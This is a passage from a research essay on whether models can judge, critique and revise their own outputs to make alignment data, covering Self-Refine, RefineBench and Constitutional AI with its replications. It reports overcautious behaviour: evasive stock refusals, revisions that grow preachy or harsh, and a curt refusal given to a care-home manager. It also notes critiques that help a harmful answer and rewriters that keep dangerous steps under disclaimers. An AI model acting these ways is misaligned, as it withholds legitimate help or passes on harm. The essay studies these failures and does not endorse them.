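Some cases fall between these rows. A model can write its own checklist before judging, but the checklist draws on what the model already knows, so it is a form of extra computation. A constitution is new information to a model that has never seen it, but closer to a reminder for a model already trained on it. That reminder may still be useful when the relevant principle is one of dozens. Kutasov and colleagues give part of the constitution to the drafter as well, which removes some of the judge's advantage.

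When GPT-4o filtered the answers of the much weaker Gemma2-9B, much of the improvement may have come from GPT-4o's greater ability. A laboratory whose best model has to judge its own answers can't get that benefit. It can use more computation for judging, but the model could have used the same computation to think for longer or write more drafts.

### Which kinds of alignment data have a gap?

A short program can perfectly check some explicit rules, such as whether a response stays under 100 words or mentions an emergency number. Judging may still be only slightly easier than writing in these cases, because a capable model rarely breaks such rules. Rules about what must never appear are harder to check. To confirm that a long response reveals no private information, a judge has to examine every sentence and consider what a reader could infer from several of them together. A single leak is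 easy to confirm once found, so a critique that quotes the sentence containing it is more useful here than a score alone.

With dangerous requests, recognising a refusal is easy, but deciding whether the request deserved one is hard, and the judge has the same knowledge as the drafter. The judge's one advantage is that it sees the finished response. It can check whether the text contains a usable dangerous step or only textbook material, whereas the drafter has to choose a direction in its first few words. But seeing a procedure written out helps little if the judge doesn't know enough chemistry to tell whether it would work. Some users will also disguise their requests, and then the judge faces the deliberate deception that worried both Leike and the commenters on Wentworth's post.

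The best direct evidence that judging is easier than writing concerns factual honesty. Davidson and colleagues distinguish the factual gap, between recalling a fact and recognising it, from two other gaps. One is the computational gap behind the P and NP argument, and the other is an aesthetic gap, in which a model prefers writing that is better than its own but can't produce it. They suggest that recognising a fact is easier partly because it usually needs only a yes or no, while recalling one means producing a whole sequence of tokens.

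In their experiments with invented facts, they also went on to train the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined slowly and levelled off much higher. A model may therefore be able to catch an error about something it can no longer recall.

A model judge is much worse at catching outdated facts. Davidson and colleagues changed the invented facts they had taught the models, then trained the models on the new versions. The models stopped giving the old answers but still accepted them as correct, along with the new ones. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 had a milder form of this problem with the weekly Billboard song chart. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A judge with this problem would accept a draft that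 repeated outdated medical guidance.

Raising the frontier models' reasoning effort didn't meaningfully improve how well they recalled or recognised facts, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept statements, whether true or false. This makes sense if the models are limited by what they have stored, since thinking for longer doesn't add a missing fact. A second model is useful but isn't an independent check. On stock prices, the GPT and Gemini models were each right more than 90% of the time, but they failed together over twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

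Even a small error rate on individual statements makes it likely that a judge will get something wrong in a long response. GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of true statements about old basketball scores. If it accepted true statements in general at that rate, and its errors were independent, it would pass all ten statements in a fully accurate response only about 11% of the time. A filter that discarded every draft containing a doubtful statement would then throw away most of the good data. Using the doubts to decide where a rewrite should express uncertainty would probably be better, although Davidson and colleagues didn't test this.

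It is harder to check whether a response weighs values well than to check a sudoku solution. In the comments on Wentworth's second post, one participant asked how to check that a particular fridge is the best choice by the buyer's own long-term values. Even a supposed proof wouldn't help, because the buyer couldn't tell whether its assumptions about those values were right. Another participant replied that the difficulty is that nobody has managed to state the problem as a computation, not that the computation is hard. A model judging its own advice has the same difficulty, and if it weighs kindness against candour badly while drafting, it will probably do the same while judging. It can still notice that a draft left something out, such as the residents' interests in the care-home case. A constitution helps more here than elsewhere because it supplies part of the standard that the model would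 otherwise lack.

Advice is hardest to judge when its harm appears later. Wei's example is a new diet of bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. The evidence needed to judge such advice doesn't exist when the judge reads the draft, so neither more computation nor a stronger model can supply it. A judge can check whether the advice to the care-home manager is lawful, protects the residents tonight and rests on consistent reasoning, but not how the inspector will react to the note in the morning.

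## Can a model find and fix the faults in its own responses?

Selecting among drafts takes only a score, but to repair a draft the model has to notice that it is bad, say what is wrong with it, and write a version without the fault. Any of these steps can fail even when the others work. In the care-home case, a judge might pass the curt refusal because it contains nothing harmful. If the judge does object, the critique might mention the cold tone but not the lack of any help for the next morning. Even with a good critique, the rewriter might add two sympathetic sentences and still send the manager to a lawyer.

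The losses multiply. Suppose a model writes one draft for each of 100 prompts, and 60 of the drafts are good. Like the judge in the earlier hundred-draft example, the model flags 70% of the bad drafts and 10% of the good ones. Suppose also that 70% of its critiques of bad drafts name the real fault, that 90% of those lead to a good rewrite, and that rewriting ruins half of the good drafts it flagged by mistake. It then flags 28 of the 40 bad drafts and repairs about 18, but spoils 3 good ones. The share of good responses rises from 60% to about 75%. In general,

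change in the share of good responses = (1 − p) · d · c · r − p · f · s

Here p is the share of drafts that are good, d is the share of bad drafts the model flags, c is the share of critiques that are right, and r is the share of right critiques that lead to a good rewrite. The share of good drafts the model flags is f, and s is the share of those flagged good drafts that the rewrite spoils. If 95 out of 100 drafts were good, a model with the same abilities would repair about two and spoil almost five. A reviser that improves a weak model's drafts overall can therefore make a strong model's drafts worse, even if its revising ability hasn't changed.

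### Measuring detection and critique separately

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) was the first careful attempt to measure these abilities separately. The OpenAI team fine-tuned five language models of varying capability, mostly on examples written by people. Each model learned to answer questions, assess whether an answer had flaws, write and judge critiques, and rewrite answers with or without a critique. Because each model learned every task, the team expected any information it had about a mistake when answering to also be available when critiquing.

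The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story about a quiet king called Steve. In that example, the answer describes a medieval kingdom, the critique is that the setting is actually a video game, and the rewrite adds that the kingdom is in Minecraft.

To put the abilities on one scale, Saunders and colleagues asked how good an answer each would deliver:

| Ability | How the answer is chosen |
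|---|---|
| Generation | The model writes one answer |
| Discrimination | The model writes two answers and keeps the one it thinks less likely to have flaws |
| Critique | The model writes two answers and a critique of each, and a person keeps the answer with the less serious valid criticism |

Discrimination minus generation is a best-of-two version of the generation-verification gap. It was positive except where the models couldn't do the task at all. Discrimination minus critique measures what a model can detect but not explain. It was positive for summaries and 3-SAT, a logic puzzle of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for a set of reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, it stayed about the same as the models became more capable.

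The positive result on summaries is notable because the method favours critique. A person discards the invalid criticisms, so a model gets some credit for lucky guesses when it critiques but not when it discriminates. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques. They also mention that a model may instead recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries are often flawed, without detecting what is wrong with this one. In either case, a developer can get a correct low score but no useful criticism to give the rewriter.

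Human judgement was the standard for the summaries, but it was unreliable. Labellers working alone found something to criticise in 54% of the model's answers, but in 78% when they could see the model's critiques. When other labellers had planted a flaw, people found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The critiques evidently contained real information, even though people rated them much less helpful than human ones.

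Saunders and colleagues then compared critique-guided rewrites with direct rewrites, letting each model keep its original answer if it judged the rewrite no better. Both kinds of rewriting improved the larger models' summaries but did little for the smaller models' summaries. Without the option to keep the original, the small models did exceptionally badly at critique-guided rewriting.

For large models, rewrites guided by a critique seemed better than direct rewrites, made without one, but only if the model first wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Because the extra critiques take computation, Saunders and colleagues also compared methods using roughly equal amounts of it. Choosing the best critique and then rewriting did about as well as writing eight fresh answers and keeping the best. Writing eight direct rewrites of one answer and keeping the best seemed to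 do better than both. The results were noisy, and the paper says only that critiques "may not be competitive" when computation is equal. Saunders and colleagues suspect that a mixture of fresh answers and repeated rewriting would be best with enough computation.

### The dispute over self-refinement

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) reported much larger benefits without any training. They prompted one model to write a draft, then criticise and rewrite it for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks and three OpenAI models.

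The largest gains came on tasks that people or GPT-4 scored by preference. For example, GPT-4's score for dialogue rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. These figures are the shares of head-to-head comparisons in which raters preferred the draft and the refined response, respectively. If refinement had done nothing, each share would have been about 50%, so the 49-point rise makes the effect look about twice as large as it was. To check whether extra attempts could explain the improvement, Madaan and colleagues compared ChatGPT's refined responses with four ordinary drafts at once, and people still preferred the refined ones.

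Models gained almost nothing on maths from revising their own answers. GPT-4's accuracy went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of solutions was that everything looked good. The gain rose above five points when an outside source revealed whether an answer was wrong.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) replied in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often make their reasoning worse when they revise it without outside feedback. Some earlier studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, so a model never revised an answer that was already correct. Without the key, every model tested lost accuracy on school-level maths and on a multiple-choice test of common sense. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on the maths after one round of revision. On the common-sense test, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key but fell to 38.1% without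 it. The wrong options on that test often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems may push it towards one of them. Huang and colleagues also found that, for the same number of responses, a majority vote over independent attempts was more accurate than a debate between copies of a model.

Huang and colleagues raise another objection that matters more for alignment data. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words. The drafting prompt didn't clearly say that it had to use all of them, but the feedback step asked which words were missing. When Huang and colleagues added that requirement to the drafting prompt, ChatGPT's first drafts covered 81.8% of the words, compared with the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reached after refinement. Refining these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%. Similarly, if only the critic sees the constitution,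 a developer could credit critique and rewriting with gains that would also come from adding the constitution to the drafting prompt.

Huang and colleagues limited their conclusion to reasoning. They thought self-correction might still work for style and safety, since models can judge whether a response is inappropriate more reliably than they can find errors in an argument. If that is right, self-refinement may work better for alignment data than for maths, at least for obvious faults such as insults or dangerous instructions.

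### Which step fails?

The evidence from this period suggests that refinements fail mostly because of the critique. Madaan and colleagues read 35 failed refinements of code and maths. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. The rewriter misapplied good feedback in only 6%. They also read 35 successful refinements, and in a third of these the rewriter fixed the problem even though the critique was partly incorrect.

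The critique also had to be specific. When ChatGPT had to rewrite a review to express the opposite sentiment, it scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and 0% with none. On making code faster, the scores were 27.5%, 26.0% and 24.8%, so a plain request to improve the code achieved most of what specific feedback did. How much a written critique improves on a direct rewrite may depend heavily on how obvious the next step is.

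*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) separates finding an error from fixing it. Models generally struggled to find the mistake in a chain of reasoning, even when it was unambiguous, but they performed better across five reasoning tasks when the researchers told them where it was.

A model's own guess about where the error is, however, can make it correct fewer errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) asked three older models to revise their wrong answers to school maths problems, with and without a hint they had written themselves about the error's location. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors without the hint and 15.5% with it. Claude 3 Haiku's rate fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. DeepSeek corrected 5 of its 30 errors without the hint and 8 with it, numbers too small to mean much, although Li writes that hints hurt all three models.

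Claude 3 Haiku also corrected far more errors than it detected. It recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong when asked whether they were right. It presumably fixed undetected errors by solving the problem again rather than by finding the mistake. GPT-3.5 recognised 82%, but Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. A useful test of detection has to include good drafts too, because false alarms lead a reviser to spoil them.

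The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that self-critique can't supply a fact the model lacks. It also calls feedback quality the main bottleneck, partly because a separately trained critic improves results. Another option is to train one model to both solve and criticise. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that learns to solve problems, criticise solutions and try again.

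### RefineBench

Most of these experiments used short problems with one right answer. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, November 2025) tested 34 models on longer and more varied work. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 fields. About a third are maths, and the rest include essay questions from the California bar exam and Korean universities.

Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, such as whether a proof gives a specific counterexample. GPT-4.1 marks a response against the list, and the response passes only if it meets every item. On a sample of problems, GPT-4.1's verdicts matched human experts' verdicts 90% of the time, and the experts considered 96% of the items appropriate.

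Each model wrote a first draft and then up to four more versions. In the unaided condition, the researchers asked it to keep refining its response or say that it was finished. In the guided condition, they told it which checklist items its last version had missed. The table gives the share of problems on which a response met the whole checklist.

| Model | First draft | Fifth version, unaided | Fifth version, guided |
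|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

The leading models gained about two points or less from refining alone, and no model gained more than 2.6. With guidance, most of the leading models ended above 90%, though GPT-5 ended at 79%. Lee and colleagues write that most open models with at least 70 billion parameters also passed 90%, but in their detailed results only DeepSeek-R1 did, and the others ended between 59% and 88%.

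The average share of items met didn't improve much either. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 72.5% to 71.4% without guidance, while GPT-5's rose from 53.4% to 58.6%. This average includes partial progress that an all-or-nothing score could hide, such as when a response goes from meeting six items to nine but still fails.

The same model did the rewriting in both conditions, so the difference comes from the information it had about its faults. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often repair a response but fail to identify what needs repair. In another test, the researchers gave feedback on only half of the checklist items. The models addressed those but still struggled with the rest, which suggests that telling a model to revise doesn't by itself make it look for other problems.

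In its first attempt at one probability problem, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly questioned its reasoning and tried other approaches. By the third version, it was checking that the existing solution was consistent, and it concluded that no substantive changes were necessary. Across the benchmark, its reasoning for later versions was about 70% shorter than for the first draft. Between the second and third versions, 19% of all checklist items went from met to missed, and only 8% went from missed to met.

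Lee and colleagues also tested giving the model the whole checklist without telling it which items it had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reached 75.8% by the fifth version, and Llama-3.1-70B reached 48.2%. For Gemini, having the criteria accounts for about 44 of the 63 points between unaided and guided refinement, and being told which items it had missed accounts for the other 19. Much of the apparent failure to find faults comes from not having the marker's criteria. Once Gemini had them, it was fairly good at checking its own response against them.

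This is encouraging for a developer who has a constitution, because a constitution also describes what a good response needs. But the objection about prompts applies again. The model wrote its first draft without the checklist, so the improvement could come from better instructions rather than from revising. Giving the model the checklist before it writes the first draft would show how much revision adds. A constitution is also much vaguer than these checklists. "Does the response use the molar mass to limit the possible formulas?" is easier to apply than an instruction to be candid and kind.

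The guided scores probably also overstate the models' ability to repair responses. Lee and colleagues wrote most of the checklists with the help of models that had seen a reference answer, and some items give away the solution. In one problem, the model must pick the three fully correct descriptions of animal mimicry out of eight, and the checklist identifies them as 1, 4 and 8. A model that receives that item as feedback can copy the answer. Real critiques of advice seldom give this much help.

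The bar-exam questions are among the closest to alignment data, since they call for a reasoned essay about someone's situation. Unaided refinement worked better there for some models. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, though both gained little in maths and statistics. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. A developer would have to test each combination of model and prompt type, because the differences between fields are larger than the average gain.

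### Results on newer models

Newer models have replaced all the leading models in RefineBench. The best evidence on repair in the newer generation comes from *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which a program handled detection and critique instead of the model. The study gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count or a required last word for a certain sentence. After each version, the program correctly listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times.

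GPT-5.6 Sol eventually satisfied all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, so the strongest models can almost always carry out exact instructions of this kind. Smaller models still fail at it, and the weakest, Qwen3 1.7B, satisfied all the rules in only 17.4% of cases. But size doesn't reliably predict how well a model does. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, ahead of the much larger Qwen3 32B at 56.0%.

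Models differ in how well they revise even when they start from the same drafts. Jiang and colleagues gave two models the same Qwen3 14B drafts, all of which had the wrong word count. Llama 3.1 8B fixed 84.6% of them, and Qwen3 14B fixed 15.8%. Failed attempts often repeated an earlier version word for word. A developer using a small model as a cheap rewriter should check that it acts on criticism before paying for better critiques.

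In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested unaided revision on five models, most of them newer than those in the 2023 dispute. They found gains more often than Huang and colleagues had, especially where answers are easy to check. On SAT puzzles, which generalize 3-SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 76% to 94% after revision, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 97% to 100%.

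Their figures for repaired and spoiled answers correspond to the two halves of the formula above. Both columns give percentages of all questions, not just of those first answered wrong or right.

| Model and test | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT puzzles | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT puzzles | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 12.8% | 13.3% |
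| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple-choice reasoning | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert-level questions | 10.6% | 9.3% |

On the puzzles, a model can confirm that a correct answer satisfies every condition, so it has little reason to change that answer. On the other tests, revision fixed a fair number of answers but spoiled nearly as many, or slightly more. Stav and colleagues compared each revised answer with a single first attempt, so their results don't show whether using the extra calls differently would have helped more.

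Two stronger models also rated about 23 types of reasoning problem for how easily a solver could check an answer. On average, revision helped more on the types that were easier to check. Film recommendation was among the types that rated low, and revision there tended to have no effect or make answers slightly worse. In Codenames, a word game with many acceptable moves, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. When a model rewrites nearly everything, its critiques no longer separate good drafts from bad ones. A developer can detect this without an answer key by counting how often review leaves a draft unchanged.

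None of these 2026 tests involved long-form advice. The nearest evidence is a study of literary translation across nine models and seven language pairs, described in another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). Refinement mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. It improved adequacy (how fully the translation conveys the original) much less, and it tended to make the text more like the refiner's own writing instead of correcting the draft's errors. Rewriting the care-home refusal could likewise make it warmer and smoother without telling the manager what to do before the inspector arrives.

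## What did critique and revision add in Constitutional AI?

Constitutional AI is the best-known case of a developer using self-critique to make alignment data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described how Anthropic trained a model to be harmless without asking people to label any harmful responses. People supplied 16 short principles, some worked examples, and labels for helpfulness only. Crowdworkers had rewarded Anthropic's earlier assistant for evasive answers, so it often answered sensitive questions with a stock refusal, like the one the care-home manager received. The researchers wanted the new model to explain its objections instead.

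### From harmful drafts to training data

The process starts with a model trained with human feedback only to be helpful, so it goes along with most requests. Bai and colleagues gave it 42,496 prompts that people had written to get a model to behave badly, and another 140,335 that a model had written in the same style. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's first response recommends an app.

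The researchers then draw a principle at random, which consists of a request for a critique and a request for a revision. For the wifi draft, the critique request is to identify anything harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal in the response. The model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law. The revision request is to rewrite the response without any such content, and the model's new response advises against the hack. This revision replaces the draft, and the cycle repeats with a newly drawn principle, for four rounds in all. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse, so the researchers put examples of both in the prompt.

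For training, Constitutional AI paired each original prompt with its revisions and left out the critiques. With four revisions per prompt, this gave about 731,000 examples. It then fine-tuned a base model on these, plus about 271,000 ordinary responses from the helpful model to keep the new one useful. The method did not filter the revisions, so bad ones went into the training set too.

Crowdworkers then compared the trained models in conversation. The model trained on revisions was less harmful than the helpful-only model, but also less helpful. It was still more harmful than a model trained on human judgements of harmlessness.

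### Most of the benefit came from the first round

Bai and colleagues scored the responses from each round with reward models trained on human preferences. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while scores for helpfulness alone fell. A reward model trained on both kinds of preference still gave the later revisions higher scores. Bai and colleagues warn that these scores become less reliable at the high end, where the later revisions are.

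*Constitutional AI* reports, from a manual reading of the responses, that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that later ones made only minor improvements. The pattern was similar in an experiment with Qwen3-8B in *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026), where safety improved substantially after one round of critique and revision, improved modestly up to the third, and then levelled off.

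An example from Bai and colleagues suggests why. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the draft gives tips on timing and on what to take. The first revision advises against stealing and mentions food banks. In its second critique, the model describes this response as "perfect", then rewrites it with almost no changes. The third critique recommends adding a statement that theft is illegal, which the response already contains. The fourth says that mentioning illegality may be too intense for young children, although no child appears in the conversation. The last revision removes the point about the law and adds a sentence about treating others with respect. After three more rounds, the answer is no more useful than the first revision, and a little preachier. For the prompts in the training set, the researchers kept all four revisions.

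The number of principles made no significant difference to harmlessness scores. This isn't very surprising, since many of the 16 principles describe harm in similar general terms. Bai and colleagues expected more principles to make the revisions more varied, which would help the later reinforcement learning, but they didn't measure variety.

A score may also miss the effect of changing the principles. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) aligned models to two constitutions, one drawn partly from people's stated values and reasons. The models performed about equally well on standard benchmarks, but the model with the values-based constitution put much more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination in its responses.

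### Rewriting without the critique

Bai and colleagues also tried asking for revisions without a critique first, and scored both kinds of rewrite with the same harmlessness reward model. Critique-guided rewrites scored higher for small models. Bai and colleagues saw no noticeable difference for large models, although they also describe critiques as "always slightly better".

Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, and found that some critiques were reasonable but many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. The researchers kept the critique step mainly because it makes the model's reasoning easier to inspect, and they thought it might help with subtler harms.

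If a critique misidentifies the fault and the rewrite fixes it anyway, the critique probably didn't cause the fix. For the large models, most of the improvement in the responses therefore seems to have come from the request to rewrite. But Bai and colleagues trained their models only on critique-guided revisions, so they didn't test whether training on direct rewrites would have produced an equally good model.

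The set-up also made critiques less necessary in two ways. First, the rewriting request already told the model to remove everything harmful or illegal, so a critique pointing out that hacking is illegal added little. Second, nearly all the drafts needed repair, because a helpful-only model was answering prompts designed to elicit harm. A reviser that rewrites everything does well under those conditions, since it has few good drafts to spoil and doesn't need to identify the bad ones.

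The care-home draft is a harder case because it contains nothing harmful, so an instruction to remove harmful content would leave it unchanged. The rewriter needs to know that the manager still has no help for the morning, and a critique is one way to provide that information.

Critiques did help in tests on tasks with less predictable faults. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) compared critique-guided and direct rewriting on planning, summarising, logic puzzles, code and story-writing. Adding a critic with 0.6 billion parameters raised average scores by 4.6 to 11.1 points on the four tasks marked in percentages. In one planning problem, the small critic flagged that a meeting lasted 60 minutes when it needed 75, which a general instruction to improve the plan wouldn't have mentioned. But these averages mix strong and weak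 models, so they don't show how much the strongest rewriter gained.

A rewriter can also make a draft worse after a good critique. Yang and colleagues read 50 cases in which a 0.6-billion-parameter rewriter made a much larger model's draft worse. In 41 of them, the critique wasn't misleading, but the rewriter changed parts of the answer that were already right.

A rewriter can sometimes fix a fault without being told what kind it is. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes rewriting harmful examples in a training set before fine-tuning. Explicitly telling the rewriter to make the answers safe had no measurable benefit over neutrally asking it to correct them.

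### One specific critique against four general ones

*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) reran the Constitutional AI loop on newer models, and its results suggest that the text given to the critic may matter more than the number of critique rounds. It used 1,000 prompts that disguise harmful requests, because current models refuse the blunt ones in older test sets. For each prompt, a model wrote a draft, then critiqued and revised it over the original four rounds using general principles. Separately, the model critiqued and revised the same draft in a single round using articles of the French penal code relevant to the request, such as those on fraud. The table gives the share of responses that GPT-5 judged harmful.

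| Model | Draft | After four rounds with general principles | After one round with the relevant law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

The old loop still removes most of the harm, and the single round does better in less than half the time. But the legal articles may not explain all of the improvement, because the two methods also used different rewriting instructions. The legal version told the model to leave out anything that could encourage harm "even in a fictional or creative context", which seems well suited to disguised requests. Delage and colleagues didn't test that instruction without the legal articles. They also excluded requests outside five chosen areas of law, and for those requests the single round would have had nothing specific to use.

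They also did not train a model on the results. Training on responses that cite the penal code might teach a model to lecture people. Delage and colleagues noticed early on that the revisions could sound strict and almost rude, so they added a request for empathy.

### Judging without rewriting

Bai and colleagues' second stage used a model to judge responses, not rewrite them. The model trained on revisions wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. Another model then judged which was less harmful, using a principle drawn at random from a second set of 16. Each label was a probability rather than a win or loss, so close calls counted for less in training. Bai and colleagues found that these labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

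This produced 182,831 preference pairs about harmlessness. A reward model trained on these pairs and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the final model significantly less harmful than the model trained only on revisions and the models trained on human feedback. It was also almost never evasive.

The judging stage therefore took the model further than the revisions had. But that stage also included reinforcement learning on nearly a million additional prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that judging is the better use of computation. Judging also depended on the revisions, whose main purpose, according to Bai and colleagues, was to shift what the model tends to write so that reinforcement learning has less exploring to do. If the helpful-only model had written both responses to the grocery-store prompt, the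 judge would often have had to choose between two sets of tips for shoplifters. All the runs with AI feedback began from the revision-trained model, so it is unclear how well judging would have worked without the revisions.

Written reasoning helped large models more in judging responses than in rewriting them. On 438 test comparisons, about half of them written to be difficult, these models picked the better response significantly more often when they reasoned in writing first. Written critiques made no noticeable difference to their rewrites. This may be because a judge has to work out how two decent responses differ, while the rewriter already knew what to remove.

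The reasoning also made the judge overconfident. After writing reasoning that favored one response, it gave that response a probability close to 100%. Limiting every label to between 40% and 60% gave better results, keeping the judge's preference but discarding nearly all its confidence. Without this limit, the trained model wrote more extreme responses. Even with these precautions, too much training made models harsh or led them to add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers.

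### Replications on small open models

Bai and colleagues found that critiques helped small models most, but small models are also more likely to write bad revisions. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated both stages with Llama 3-8B, which is about a sixth the size of Anthropic's model. The model criticised and revised its own answers to harmful questions, and Zhang fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of the results. GPT-4o then judged pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model, and Zhang used about 5,000 of these preference pairs for direct preference optimisation.

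On a standard set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, a relative reduction of 40.8%. Helpfulness fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46 on a ten-point conversation test. Most of that loss came in the second turn, where the score dropped by one point. Because Zhang tested only the final model, we can't tell how much of the change came from the revisions and how much from GPT-4o's judgements.

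The loss of helpfulness may come from a lack of ordinary helpful responses in the fine-tuning data. Bai and colleagues mixed in many of these, but Zhang doesn't mention doing so.

The final model also ended some answers by wishing the user a great day over and over. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which ended in repeated emojis, and calls it model collapse, meaning the degeneration that can occur when models train on their own output. Zhang concludes that smaller models may struggle to improve themselves and that the ability emerges with size, but one 8B model with a visible defect in its data is weak evidence for this. The failure is better evidence that revisions need a filter, which neither recipe had. A short program could have removed the emojis before training, and Zhang recommends this kind of clean-up.

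Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, examined the critiques and rewrites themselves, without any training. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and first suppressed each model's tendency to refuse by removing one direction from its internal activity. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and rewrote them once. The two models built on Llama improved most. One of these, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons before it answers, eliminated harmful content in several of the six categories. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved much less.

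Failures took two forms. Gemma and Qwen mostly missed the harm in their critiques, and some critiques even suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. Llama 3.1 often identified the harm correctly, but then added warnings to the answer and left the dangerous content in place. The DeepSeek model's failures were a mix of both.

A better critic might help when the critique misses the harm, but if the critique is right and the rewriter still keeps the dangerous instructions under a warning, the developer needs a better rewriter or a judge that rejects the result. The second failure is also easier to overlook, because an answer full of warnings looks responsible at a glance. Training on such answers would teach a model to give dangerous instructions with a disclaimer.

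Gemma and Qwen retained some knowledge of harm, since both still answered more than 80% of multiple-choice questions about illegal activities correctly. But when Chacón Menke and Phan asked Qwen directly whether a situation was wrong, it almost always answered no. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar difference between what a model can detect and what it puts into a critique. Here, the procedure that removed refusals may have caused part of the damage, since Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell by 20 points, to near chance, while the Llama models' scores hardly changed. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about the models' architectures than Chacón Menke and Phan suggest. Differences between categories are also uncertain because each category had only 15 prompts.

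### How Anthropic uses its constitution now

Anthropic began training Claude models with Constitutional AI in 2023 and says the method has changed significantly since. In its January 2026 announcement, Anthropic lists four kinds of data that Claude makes with the constitution: responses, rankings, material that helps it learn and understand the document, and conversations to which the document might be relevant. The responses and rankings correspond roughly to the two stages of the 2022 method. Anthropic doesn't mention a critique step or say how much of each kind of data it uses.

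These are also only part of the training. Kutasov and colleagues say Anthropic aligns Claude using documents written to reflect the constitution, example responses to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in varied settings.

The constitution itself has changed more visibly, from a list of separate principles to a document that explains its reasoning. Anthropic made this change because it believes a model needs to understand the reasons to behave well in unfamiliar situations. The 2026 revision that Lowet and Kurzeja used has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book.

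A developer can't usefully pick a random sentence from a document like that. In Kutasov and colleagues' recipe, the rewriter instead reads the section relevant to the conversation. That section may partly substitute for a critique, since it describes what a good response should take into account, but it can't show which of those things the draft left out.

The change also makes faults harder to identify. Askell and colleagues favour good judgement over strict rules in most cases, but they acknowledge that clear rules make violations easier to spot. The model that revised the wifi answer in 2022 only had to remove illegal advice. A model revising the reply to the care-home manager has to weigh honesty with the inspector, the residents' safety and the manager's fear of losing the home. Two careful readers of the constitution could disagree about whether it balanced them well.

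## When does rewriting a response beat filtering it out?

Rewriting can produce a response better than any of the drafts, while filtering can only pick the best one. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025) compares selection to Darwinian evolution, in which a useful trait can spread only if some individual already has it. It compares rewriting to Lamarckian evolution, in which individuals adapt to their surroundings and pass the changes on.

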